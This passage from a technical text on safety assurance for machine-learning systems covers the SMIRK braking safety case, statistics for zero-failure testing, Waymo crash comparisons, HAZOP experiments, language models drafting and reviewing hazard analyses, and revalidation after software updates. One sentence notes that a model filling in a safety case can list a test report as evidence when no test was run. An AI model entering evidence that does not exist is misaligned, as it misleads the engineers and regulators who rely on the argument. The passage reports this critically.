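In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied the 2021 version of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and published the whole safety case. They believe it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK first uses radar to find any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLO model then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. If it does, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The detector is an autoencoder, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unfamiliar. SMIRK brakes at full power only if the object passes these checks and some simple rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in midair.

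The two main dangers in the hazard analysis were that SMIRK could miss a pedestrian and that it could brake for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They limited the operating domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian.

The dataset contains 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated people, and 20 for each of five shapes such as cones and cubes. The detector was trained on two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model verified it on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The next table shows the main results on the verification images.

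| Measure | Limit | YOLO alone | With the out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

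YOLO alone produced too many false positives. The out-of-distribution detector corrected this by rejecting all the shapes, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927.

Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met every requirement. However, one requirement, as written, is that 99% of five-frame sequences should contain no more than one miss, while their results table allows 3% of sequences to contain two or more. The measured 2.3% meets the table's limit but not the written requirement.

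The miss rate for the construction worker is also above the 7% limit within 50 m, although the average for all three people is 3.2%. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses (92%), all of which occurred within 50 m. He appears in about a third of the images at that range, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 8.4% of those. Borg and colleagues examined the child separately as the most troublesome group and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 m, but they did not do the same for the worker.

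A likely reason is that nobody in the training images wore work clothes. SMIRK must reject false positives that don't resemble the training data, but it must also recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. The autoencoder can't always distinguish an unfamiliar object from an unfamiliar person, so these two requirements conflict for people unlike those in the training data.

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, and it started braking in all of them. In two, the car still hit the pedestrian, once at 3.11 m/s and once at 15.99 m/s after an initial speed of 16 m/s. Both tests count as passes because the criterion only required SMIRK to start braking. In the faster collision, the pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 m away, which left about a second before impact. Hard braking should slow a car by several metres per second in that time,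 so the result deserved further investigation.

The simulated scenes contain only what someone has programmed, and they barely vary apart from moving clouds. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this especially limits what the model can learn about objects other than pedestrians. They also gave every person the same radar signature. They have not systematically analysed how well their safety case would carry over to a real vehicle.

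### How many tests without a failure

Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt about the failure rate. Let *p* be the probability that a component fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim that the failure rate is below *p*, the developers need enough trials that a component with a failure rate of *p* would be unlikely to pass them all. If α is the largest acceptable chance of being misled in this way, they need

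(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln α. Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − *p*).

To show with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 (*p* = 0.0001), the developers need 29,956 trials without a failure. For small *p*, this number is close to 3/*p*. If one trial fails, they need about 47,400 trials in total.

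The 95% means that a component with a failure rate of one in 10,000 or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test. It is not the probability that the claim is true.

A small number of successes is weak evidence of a low failure rate. SMIRK started to brake in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but even if these were a random sample of its use, the same formula gives a failure rate that could be as high as 11% at the same level of confidence. Borg and colleagues repeated the scenarios with every value changed by up to 10%. If these runs counted as 25 more independent trials, the limit would still be 5.8%.

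### Driverless miles and road deaths

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles have a lower rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

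Ten years later, Waymo has come very close to that distance. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, it drove 50 million of them from April to June, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

This does not complete the demonstration, because the calculation holds only if there are no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo's vehicle may not have been at fault, but excluding the death for that reason would require excluding similar deaths from the human figure. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough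 miles to report fatal crashes separately.

Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide better statistics. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the 68% figure as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

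Waymo's 95% figure corresponds to 55 fewer serious crashes, so the company must have expected about 58 and recorded about three. With so few crashes, the true rate could be more than twice the recorded rate. Even then, Waymo would have over 85% fewer serious crashes than its estimate for human drivers. That estimate is a larger source of uncertainty, because it may not describe people driving in the same conditions.

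When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it raises the human drivers' injury figures by 32% to account for unreported crashes. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, the company says that its cities have almost no snow and that the comparison cannot account for every difference, such as the time of day. The comparison excludes freeways too. The IIHS also had to make adjustments, and judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles would have been reported to the police if a human had been driving.

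Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the figures for human drivers include old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the comparison mainly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to a claim that the driving software is better than an attentive person in an equally modern car. It matters less to a pedestrian, who shares the road with the existing mix of drivers and cars.

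The results are good evidence that Waymo's service has been safer than ordinary driving in the places and conditions it covers. But they apply to the whole vehicle rather than to a single learned component, and they became available only after millions of people had shared the road with its vehicles. Waymo calls them "retrospective validation" and uses its safety case to decide whether a vehicle is ready.

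### When the calculation does not apply

The zero-failure formula assumes that trials are independent. At ten frames a second, 29,956 frames last about 50 minutes, and a detector might pass them all while tracking the same few people down one street. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images come from 1,848 pedestrian scenarios and 40 scenarios with shapes. The pedestrian images show only three different people, so the sample size for estimating how well the detector recognises new kinds of people is three.

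The test conditions must also match those in use. A difference between them, called distribution shift, weakens the evidence even if every test was correct. Suppose the hospital shuttle's detector passes 30,000 independent trials, all in summer. If 1% of its later journeys are in conditions the tests did not cover, and it misses half the people on those journeys, its overall miss rate will be about 0.5%. This is 50 times the limit of one in 10,000, and more summer tests would not reveal the problem.

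Even a representative test can fail to show that a detector performs badly on a rare group. Suppose wheelchair users make up 0.2% of the people the shuttle encounters, so that 60 of the 30,000 trials involve one. If the detector misses 3% of wheelchair users and nobody else, its overall miss rate is 0.006%, which meets the limit. It would also have a 16% chance of detecting all 60 wheelchair users in the test, and the writers could then truthfully report no misses.

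The 60 successful trials show only that the miss rate for wheelchair users is below about 5%. To support the same limit for them as for everyone else, the testers would need 29,956 trials with wheelchair users, and they would have to wait for about 15 million ordinary encounters to get that many. Recruiting wheelchair users for the trials is more practical. The IIHS results also differ between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small.

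The formula assumes that developers test one unchanged model. If they retrain it, they must show why the earlier results still apply. They can also mislead themselves by testing many models on the same data. A model that is just bad enough to fail the requirement has a 5% chance of passing the test. If they test 20 such models on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. AMLAS therefore keeps the verification data from the developers until they have chosen a model.

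The labels have to be correct as well. At a miss rate of one in 10,000, a detector would miss about three people in 30,000 images. If the labellers overlooked 15 people because they were hard to see, the detector could miss all 15 without the test recording a failure. SMIRK avoids this problem because its labels come from the simulator, which stores every person's position. Even so, Borg and colleagues found cases where a few barely visible pixels made the labelled box much larger, so the test counted a reasonable detection as an error.

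### Monitors and backup channels

Since tests alone cannot establish very low failure rates, developers often add something to catch the component's errors, such as a run-time monitor that checks the component or its surroundings while the system operates. In their safety case templates, Bloomfield and colleagues combine an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. On the shuttle, these might detect fog, a dirty lens and a speed too high for the distance the camera can see. The shuttle would then slow down or stop.

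The value of a monitor depends on what the system does with its warnings. SMIRK's out-of-distribution detector runs only after YOLO has reported a pedestrian, and its warning cancels the braking. It can prevent ghost braking, but it cannot make SMIRK brake for a pedestrian YOLO has missed. Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so one false alarm could leave the construction worker unprotected. If the shuttle instead slowed down after a warning, a false alarm would usually only delay the journey.

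A detector can also fail on a familiar image or succeed on an unfamiliar one, so an image's unfamiliarity does not show that the detector's answer is wrong. Borg and colleagues found that their autoencoder, given the whole image, could detect large changes such as nightfall but could not reliably pick out small shapes against the background. It worked better when they gave it only the area around the object. It remained unreliable within 10 m of the car, so they switched it off at that range.

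A backup channel performs a simpler version of the same task. For example, a lidar could stop the shuttle whenever any solid object is less than 5 m ahead, without identifying the object. Engineers can specify and test this rule much more easily than a learned detector.

Whether the two channels back each other up depends on how they are connected. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 1% of people independently. If either sensor can stop the shuttle, the shuttle fails to stop for only 0.01% of people but responds to false alarms from both. If the shuttle stops only when both detect a person, it has fewer false alarms but fails to stop for 1.99% of people. SMIRK uses the second arrangement. Its camera examines only objects that its radar has found, so neither sensor can make up for a pedestrian the other misses.

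A monitor may also be more likely to fail when the model does, just as fog can affect a camera and a lidar at the same time. SMIRK's YOLO model and the autoencoder that monitors it were trained on images of the same three people, so a construction worker was outside the training data for both.

To measure this dependence, testers have to examine the monitor on cases where the model fails. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of these failures, they need it to catch 299 in a row. If the model fails once in 10,000 trials, collecting that many failures would take about 3 million trials. In practice, testers have to create most of the failures artificially, for example by covering part of the lens or altering images, and then justify the claim that these resemble the failures that will occur in use.

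## How reliably people and language models apply the methods

Errors in a hazard analysis are hard to count because nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards to check it against. Researchers therefore measure how well people apply these methods by comparing their results with a substitute, such as an expert's worksheet or the combined findings of a large group.

### People working alone with guide words

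Two controlled experiments in Poland tested 18 software engineering students and later 82 professionals. The participants read a software specification made up of use cases and had an hour to list events that could interrupt each step, such as a customer trying to pay with an expired card. The experimenters randomly assigned some of them to apply HAZOP's eleven guide words and let the others work in their own way. They then pooled all the participants' findings. They left out 18 of the professionals, whose results were incomplete.

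In both experiments, people with guide words found a larger share of the possible events in the steps they reached, and the difference was statistically significant. But the average shares were low, ranging from 15% for professionals without guide words to 26% for students with them.

The guide words also made people 1.7 to 2.5 times slower. No group's average share was more than about 1.7 times another's (26/15), so people without guide words probably listed at least as many events in the hour, spread over more steps. Guide words made the search more thorough at each step, which helps only if the team has time to finish every step.

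These percentages overstate how well the participants did, because the pooled list contains only events that somebody thought of. The experimenters also removed events that the software could not detect, such as displaying the wrong form. That makes sense for use cases, since a program cannot respond to something it cannot detect, but in a hazard analysis such events are often the most important, as when the hospital shuttle's camera misses a person.

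A HAZOP is normally done by a team, which should find more events than one person would. If five people each independently found 26% of the events, together they would find about 78% (1 − 0.74⁵). People tend to notice the same obvious events, which would lower this figure, although discussion might raise it.

Participants used the guide word "no" for about 48% of the relevant events and "as well as" for less than 1%. This supports Molloy and McDermid's suspicion that a shorter list might be enough. However, "no" also came first on the list, which may have increased its use, and another kind of system might need different words.

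### Second teams and later accidents

According to *A novel knowledge graph development for industry design* (2021), one weakness of HAZOP is that different expert teams produce different reports for the same process. A second team is still useful because the overlap between the two teams' lists of hazards gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed.

Suppose team A lists 20 hazards of the hospital shuttle, team B lists 18, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, there are 18/0.6 = 30 in total. The two lists together contain 26, so about four are missing. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently. If both overlook the same unusual hazards, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low.

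Comparing a HAZOP worksheet with later accidents can make a good study look useless, because designers remove the hazards that the team found. If a team finds 90 of a plant's 100 hazards and the designers remove all 90, every later accident will come from the ten that the team missed. Crawley's comparison of the Clyde platform with Deepwater Horizon avoids this problem because the vessel failed on a different rig, but it is one case chosen with hindsight.

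There is little evidence about how reliably people apply the methods. A systematic survey of risk analysis methods for IT systems found very few papers that evaluated them empirically. The Polish experiments are better designed than most comparisons of methods, but they measured individuals reading software requirements, which is a very different task from studying a robot as a team.

### Faulty reasoning in real safety cases

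In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight looked for logical fallacies in three industrial safety cases. A fallacy is a step in which the premises do not properly support the conclusion. For example, a writer might argue that the shuttle's detector never misses anyone because nobody has reported a miss, even though nobody has checked for misses.

Greenwell and his colleagues concluded that the frequency of fallacies was "significant". Three cases are enough to show that fallacies occur in real safety cases, but too few to estimate how common they are. A fallacy also doesn't necessarily mean the system is dangerous, since the argument's conclusion may be true for reasons the writer left out.

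Reviewers have to find such steps in very long documents. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may have to extract the argument from this material before they can judge it, and some end up commenting mainly on its presentation.

Better reviews would improve the arguments, but according to Habli and colleagues, the evidence that safety cases make systems safer is poor.

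### Language models filling in worksheets

Engineers have begun to use large language models for hazard analysis. In an early experiment, described in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), an analyst asked ChatGPT about possible causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that 64% of ChatGPT's responses contained useful information. It also cites Charalampidou and colleagues, who found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) reports weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when the models did an STPA on their own.

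*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared complete HAZOP worksheets produced by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini with one prepared by experts. The models were all given the same piping diagram and instructions. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

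The gap is possible because two rows can share nearly all their words and differ in meaning. "High pressure because the outlet valve is closed" differs by only one word from "high pressure because the outlet valve is open", but an open outlet would normally lower the pressure.

Gemini produced the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate, fewer than 13 of these would be valid, and an engineer would have to find and discard more than 21. LLAMA's worksheets cost about one cent each, so checking would account for nearly all the expense. Most of the proposed safeguards were procedural, such as telling an operator to check a gauge, and unlike a relief valve, these work only if the operator remembers.

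The validity rate doesn't measure omissions. A worksheet with two scenarios, both valid, would score 100% and could still miss most of the hazards. A very long worksheet can also be incomplete. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o in an STPA of an app that recommends walking trails. It produced 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars, which they merged into 50, or about 23 entries per distinct hazard. They thought they would otherwise have missed some of these, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. They did not compare the list with one made by human analysts.

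### Rating the risk: the SAFARI benchmark

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the stronger models that OpenAI and Google have released since GPT-4o on 1,000 cases from a set of 3,000. The cases come from car makers' and suppliers' hazard analysis and risk assessment, the step in ISO 26262 that rates how dangerous a malfunction would be in different situations. In every case, the malfunction is that the car produces drive force nobody asked for.

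Each model received details such as the road, weather, speeds and other road users. It had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate exposure (how often the situation arises), severity, and controllability (how easily people could avoid the harm). A table in ISO 26262 converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, and a rating of QM means ordinary quality management is enough.

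Wu and colleagues tested nine models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, two sizes of Qwen3.5, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1. The researchers gave each model three worked examples and tested it with and without an instruction to write out its reasoning first, for a total of 18 configurations. For comparison, they also wrote a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

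They scored the ratings by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each class, F1 combines how often a model is right when it chooses that class with the share of the class's true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. If 60% of cases were QM and a model always answered QM, its accuracy would be 60%. Its F1 would be 0.75 for QM and 0 for each of the other three classes, giving a macro-F1 of about 0.19.

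| Rating | Simple rules | Best model | Configurations that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 (GPT-5.5) | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 (GPT-5.5) | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 (GPT-5.5) | 5 of 18 |

In one case, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is crossing 33 m ahead of a car that is travelling at 40 km/h and slowing down. The experts judged this easy to control and rated it ASIL B. A model judged it hard to control, which raised the rating to ASIL D. The experts' rating is plausible, because a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² would stop in about 20 m, provided the brakes overcome the unwanted drive force.

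That mistake would waste money. Rating a case too low is more dangerous, because a QM rating removes the need for special safety measures. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C received a QM rating. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%.

Wu and colleagues' own table does not support their claim that the models generally did well at describing hazardous events. Scores for naming the people at risk were mostly close to the maximum of 1, but the best score for connecting the malfunction to the event in the given situation was 0.200. Models often left out details such as a bend or a slippery surface. In the paper's example, the model's description omits the downhill road that the experts mention. The scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope either, so the model may have lost marks for omitting a detail that wasn't in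 its input.

The benchmark also treats the experts' ratings as correct. Two safety engineers who separately reviewed the existing ratings agreed on about 90% of them, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Engineers without existing ratings to review might agree less often.

SAFARI supplies the malfunction in every case, so it tests how models assess a known problem but not whether they would find it. The results also don't cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model than GPT-5.5 that the company began to release in September 2026. It may do better, but a model's general ability is a poor guide to performance on this test, since the small DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.259 on ASIL, almost the same as GPT-5.5.

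### Language models and safety cases

*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) compared safety cases written by GPT-4 with three published ones. GPT-4's versions were close in meaning to the originals but only moderately accurate, much like the HAZOP worksheets. GPT-4 may have seen the published cases in training.

According to Yu and colleagues, Odu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o fill in formal safety case patterns, and in 2025 applied the approach to Baidu Apollo, a Chinese platform for automated driving. A pattern constrains the argument's structure, but someone still has to check what the model fills in, because it can enter "pedestrian test report" as evidence even if no one has run the test.

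Yu and colleagues instead tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four GSN cases, including one for Apollo's trajectory prediction and one for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. Each model reviewed every case five times for each combination of four review criteria and three kinds of instructions, which produced 960 reviews. There was no agreed list of the cases' faults to check the reviews against, so one of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

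DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average rating of 1.95 (lower is better) when it had step-by-step instructions and a worked example. GPT-4o did worst, with 3.59 when it had neither. The ratings depend on one person's judgement, although two researchers had agreed on the rating guidelines.

The pump's safety case has known faults, so checking whether the models find them is a more objective test. It uses the label G3 for two different goals, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. DeepSeek-R1 found that the goal about giving too much has no support. Gemini wrongly flagged both goals as unsupported, although the goal about giving too little has evidence beneath it. All four models missed some unsupported goals and did not consistently find every duplicate label.

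A language model is more useful for raising objections that depend on meaning, since an ordinary program could find every duplicate label and every goal with nothing beneath it. For the Apollo case, DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasonable defeater that two goals relied on the same operational testing logs, which might not cover both. Someone has to read the logs to find out whether they do.

Each model also scored the quality of the safety cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement between the models with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was below zero in nine of twelve comparisons and never rose above 0.15. A developer could therefore get a higher or lower score for the same safety case by switching models.

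The makers of all four models have since released stronger ones, so the error rates are out of date. Yu and colleagues also cite a critical review by Graydon and Lehman (2025), who concluded that researchers could not yet say whether language models can do this kind of work.

### The competence shadow

An engineer would usually check a model's worksheet. Siddique argues that this check is a weak safeguard, because seeing the AI's answer first narrows what the engineer considers. Siddique calls this effect the competence shadow and describes four ways it arises.

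| Mechanism | Effect on the engineer | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The AI's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of | 0.8 of the possible hazards remain within reach |
| Attention | Checking the rows leaves less effort for finding missing ones | 0.3 of the effort goes into searching |
| Confidence | The engineer doubts a hazard that the AI did not list | 0.7 of such findings survive |
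| Time pressure | Managers shorten the schedule because the AI is fast | 0.6 of the time remains |

Let *q*ₐ be the share of hazards the AI finds, and *q*ₕ the share an engineer would find alone. If the engineer keeps everything the AI got right, the share found by the two together is

*Q* = *q*ₐ + (1 − *q*ₐ) × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × *q*ₕ.

With *q*ₐ = 0.65 and *q*ₕ = 0.85, *Q* is about 0.68, so an engineer who would have found 85% of the hazards without help finds 68% when starting from the AI's list. Siddique calculates 90% if the engineer works first and then asks the AI to look for gaps, 88% if people and the AI work separately and combine their lists, and 84% if the AI only handles tasks such as formatting.

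Siddique states that these percentages are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The supporting data come from other work, such as a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Such data make the mechanisms plausible for hazard analysis but are little help in estimating the size of their effects.

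The calculations also have problems. Siddique says that starting from the AI's list does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of the hazards, but the threshold from the paper's formula is about 84%. The 88% for separate work assumes three human analysts. With one, the formula gives 84%, less than the 85% the analyst would find alone, even though adding a second list cannot remove hazards from the first. The 90% assumes that the engineer who works first has the full amount of time. If managers also cut that time by 40%, the result falls to about 67%.

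The advice to make a list before looking at the AI's is still sensible, because it takes little effort and preserves an independent view. Researchers could test it by planting hazards in a design and giving some engineers the AI's worksheet at the start and others only after they had finished their own. The important measure would be how many of the hazards missing from the AI's worksheet each group found. Lee and colleagues' validity rates cannot be used as *q*ₐ in such a calculation, because they measure the share of the AI's rows that were right, not the share of real hazards it found.

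### Omissions and unsupported steps

A reviewer can find an unsupported step in a safety argument by reading it closely, because the claim is written down and its evidence is either missing or about something else. An omitted hazard does not appear in the document, so the reviewer has to think of it independently or notice that a node or guide word has no entry.

Language models make false entries in HAZOP tables and also leave out real hazards. An engineer who knows the plant can cross out a false row, such as one saying that an open outlet valve will raise the pressure. But the engineer may correct every row and still not notice that the model left out a blocked relief line. In a safety case, a model may also write a fluent justification for an unsupported step, and the reviewer then has to open the test report to see whether it covers the claim.

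As with the diver near the pipeline, reviewing the argument more carefully does little to correct an incomplete worksheet. Someone has to compare the worksheet with a source its authors did not use, such as a hospital porter's account of a normal day on the shuttle's route.

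## Keeping the analysis and the argument valid after release

A HAZOP worksheet and a safety case describe a system as it was when engineers wrote them. Operators then replace parts, extend routes and install new software, which makes the documents partly inaccurate.

### The rule for chemical plants

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) requires US employers who handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to update and revalidate their hazard analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current plant. The team that does this must include someone who knows the particular process and someone who knows the analysis method, which may be HAZOP. Employers must also consider safety whenever they change the plant.

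The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rule, does not extend the five years for a plant that has shut down. OSHA (2019) explained in a letter that an employer who completes an analysis on 1 January 2020 must revalidate it by 1 January 2025. If the plant is shut down and empty on that date, the employer can delay the revalidation but must finish it before bringing the chemicals back.

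Between these reviews, the employer needs a written procedure for managing change. Before changing chemicals, equipment, technology or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The rule doesn't require a new HAZOP each time, so engineers can decide that a short review is enough. A separate US rule on chemical accidents, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Hazard review*, requires a review after every major change, and any issues must be resolved before the changed process starts up.

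OSHA's procedure exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A new pump with the same flow, pressure rating and materials would qualify. A retrained detector is different because its specification covers so little of what it does. The new version might still detect most people from 7 m away, as its specification requires, but respond differently to people carrying umbrellas. Engineers should therefore treat retraining as a change, even if the new network has the same size and connections.

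Software also changes much faster than a plant. In spring 2023, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, recalled software that could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists two affected versions with labels dated four weeks apart, 12 January and 9 February. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, all the affected vehicles had received an update by 25 March, nine days before the company submitted its recall report.

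A developer that released a version every four weeks would produce about 65 in five years. A five-yearly review can still catch gradual changes around the system, such as a new hospital entrance on the shuttle's route, but the developer has to review software changes at each release.

### What an update leaves standing

Suppose the hospital's engineers retrain the shuttle's detector with more winter photographs and change nothing else. They then check what each entry in the worksheet and the safety case depends on.

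| Entry | Does it still hold? | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Worksheet row: the detector reports a person too late | The deviation and consequence hold, because the detector has the same job; the list of causes may be incomplete | Look for new causes |
| Braking tests from 15 km/h | Yes, if the new detector runs as fast as the old one | Time it on the shuttle's own computer |
| 98 approaches to a mannequin in low sun | No, because they tested the old detector | Repeat them |
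| Monitor that flags unfamiliar images | Doubtful, because it compares images with the old training data | Adjust and retest it |
| Lidar rule: stop for any solid object within 5 m | Yes, because the rule does not use the camera | Keep the old results |
| Top claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe | Not until the claims beneath it have support again | Reassess it last |

The braking tests show why engineers have to look beyond the part they changed. At 15 km/h the shuttle covers 4.2 m every second, so a detector that takes 0.1 s longer would increase the stopping distance by 0.4 m, from 5.0 m to 5.4 m. The shuttle would still stop within the 7 m detection distance, but the 5.0 m figure in the safety case would be wrong.

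Retraining adjusts weights throughout the network, so it can change how the detector responds even to objects that nobody added, removed or relabelled. To find these changes, the engineers run the old and retrained detectors on the same test images and compare the results for each group of people. In this hypothetical test, a miss means the detector did not report the person from 7 m away.

| People in the test | Number | Old detector's misses | New detector's misses |
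|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 17,000 | 34 (0.20%) | 17 (0.10%) |
| Children | 2,000 | 4 (0.20%) | 3 (0.15%) |
| Porters pushing beds | 1,000 | 2 (0.20%) | 8 (0.80%) |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 40 (0.20%) | 28 (0.14%) |

The overall miss rate falls by 30%, but the rate for porters quadruples. A likely cause is that the winter photographs came from streets and car parks, so beds now make up a smaller share of the training data.

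Eight misses is a small number, so the engineers should ask whether chance could explain the increase. Suppose the new detector misses the same two porters as the old one and six more. If the detectors were equally good with porters, each changed result would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the probability that all six would be losses is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The evidence is weaker if the engineers compared twenty groups and picked out the worst, but it is still a good reason to delay the release and photograph more beds.

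As with the underwater vehicle's docking cage, a claim about the average would hide the problem, while a separate claim for porters with a limit of 0.25% would fail. The engineers could retrain the new detector with more images of beds, or use it only on routes where nobody pushes beds. Keeping the old detector also has a drawback, because it misses twice as many adults on foot. Whatever they choose, the engineers need to add "person partly hidden by a bed" to the worksheet as a cause and test the correction on fresh images.

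Wagner and Carlan want software to do the first pass of this work. Engineers link each claim to the test reports and design documents it depends on, and when one of these changes, the software marks the affected parts of the argument for review. The software can follow only recorded links. It would mark the 98 approaches in low sun, but it would miss the monitor if nobody had recorded that the monitor depends on the detector's training data.

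### Safety performance indicators

Engineers also need to notice when a claim fails even though nobody has changed the system. UL 4600 calls for a monitoring plan built around safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold chosen so that crossing it contradicts a particular claim in the safety case. Wagner and Carlan distinguish SPIs from evidence, which developers usually collect before an assessment to support a claim. The shuttle's average detection distance becomes an SPI only when the engineers name the claim that would fail if the distance dropped below a stated value.

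Here is an SPI with invented numbers. The claim is that the shuttle's detector reports at least 99.9% of people from 7 m or farther. The SPI is the monthly share of people it reports late (closer than 7 m) or not at all, and the threshold is 0.1%. In a month with 20,000 encounters, the threshold allows 20 late or missing reports.

Suppose the engineers count 23. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, they would count at least 23 in about 28% of months, so the breach is a reason to investigate but not yet proof that the claim is false. At that rate, they would count 35 or more in only about 0.15% of months. They might therefore decide in advance to investigate at 21 and reduce the speed limit at 35, because if they wait until after a bad month to decide, they will be tempted to explain it away.

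The detector's output doesn't include the people it misses, so the engineers need another source of data to count them. They could have someone review a sample of lidar recordings, provided the lidar doesn't miss the same people.

Wagner and Carlan call an SPI lagging if it measures the risk directly in operation, through crashes, near misses or broken traffic rules. A leading SPI measures something that may predict harm, such as sensor malfunctions or perception failures, and developers can start to collect it in simulation. Other SPIs cover the organisation; for the shuttle, the hospital might count HAZOP actions more than a month overdue.

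All the SPIs should be within their limits at launch, when data are still scarce. If a later breach contradicts the safety case, the developer has to find the cause and correct the system or the argument, and may have to take the fleet off the road meanwhile.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

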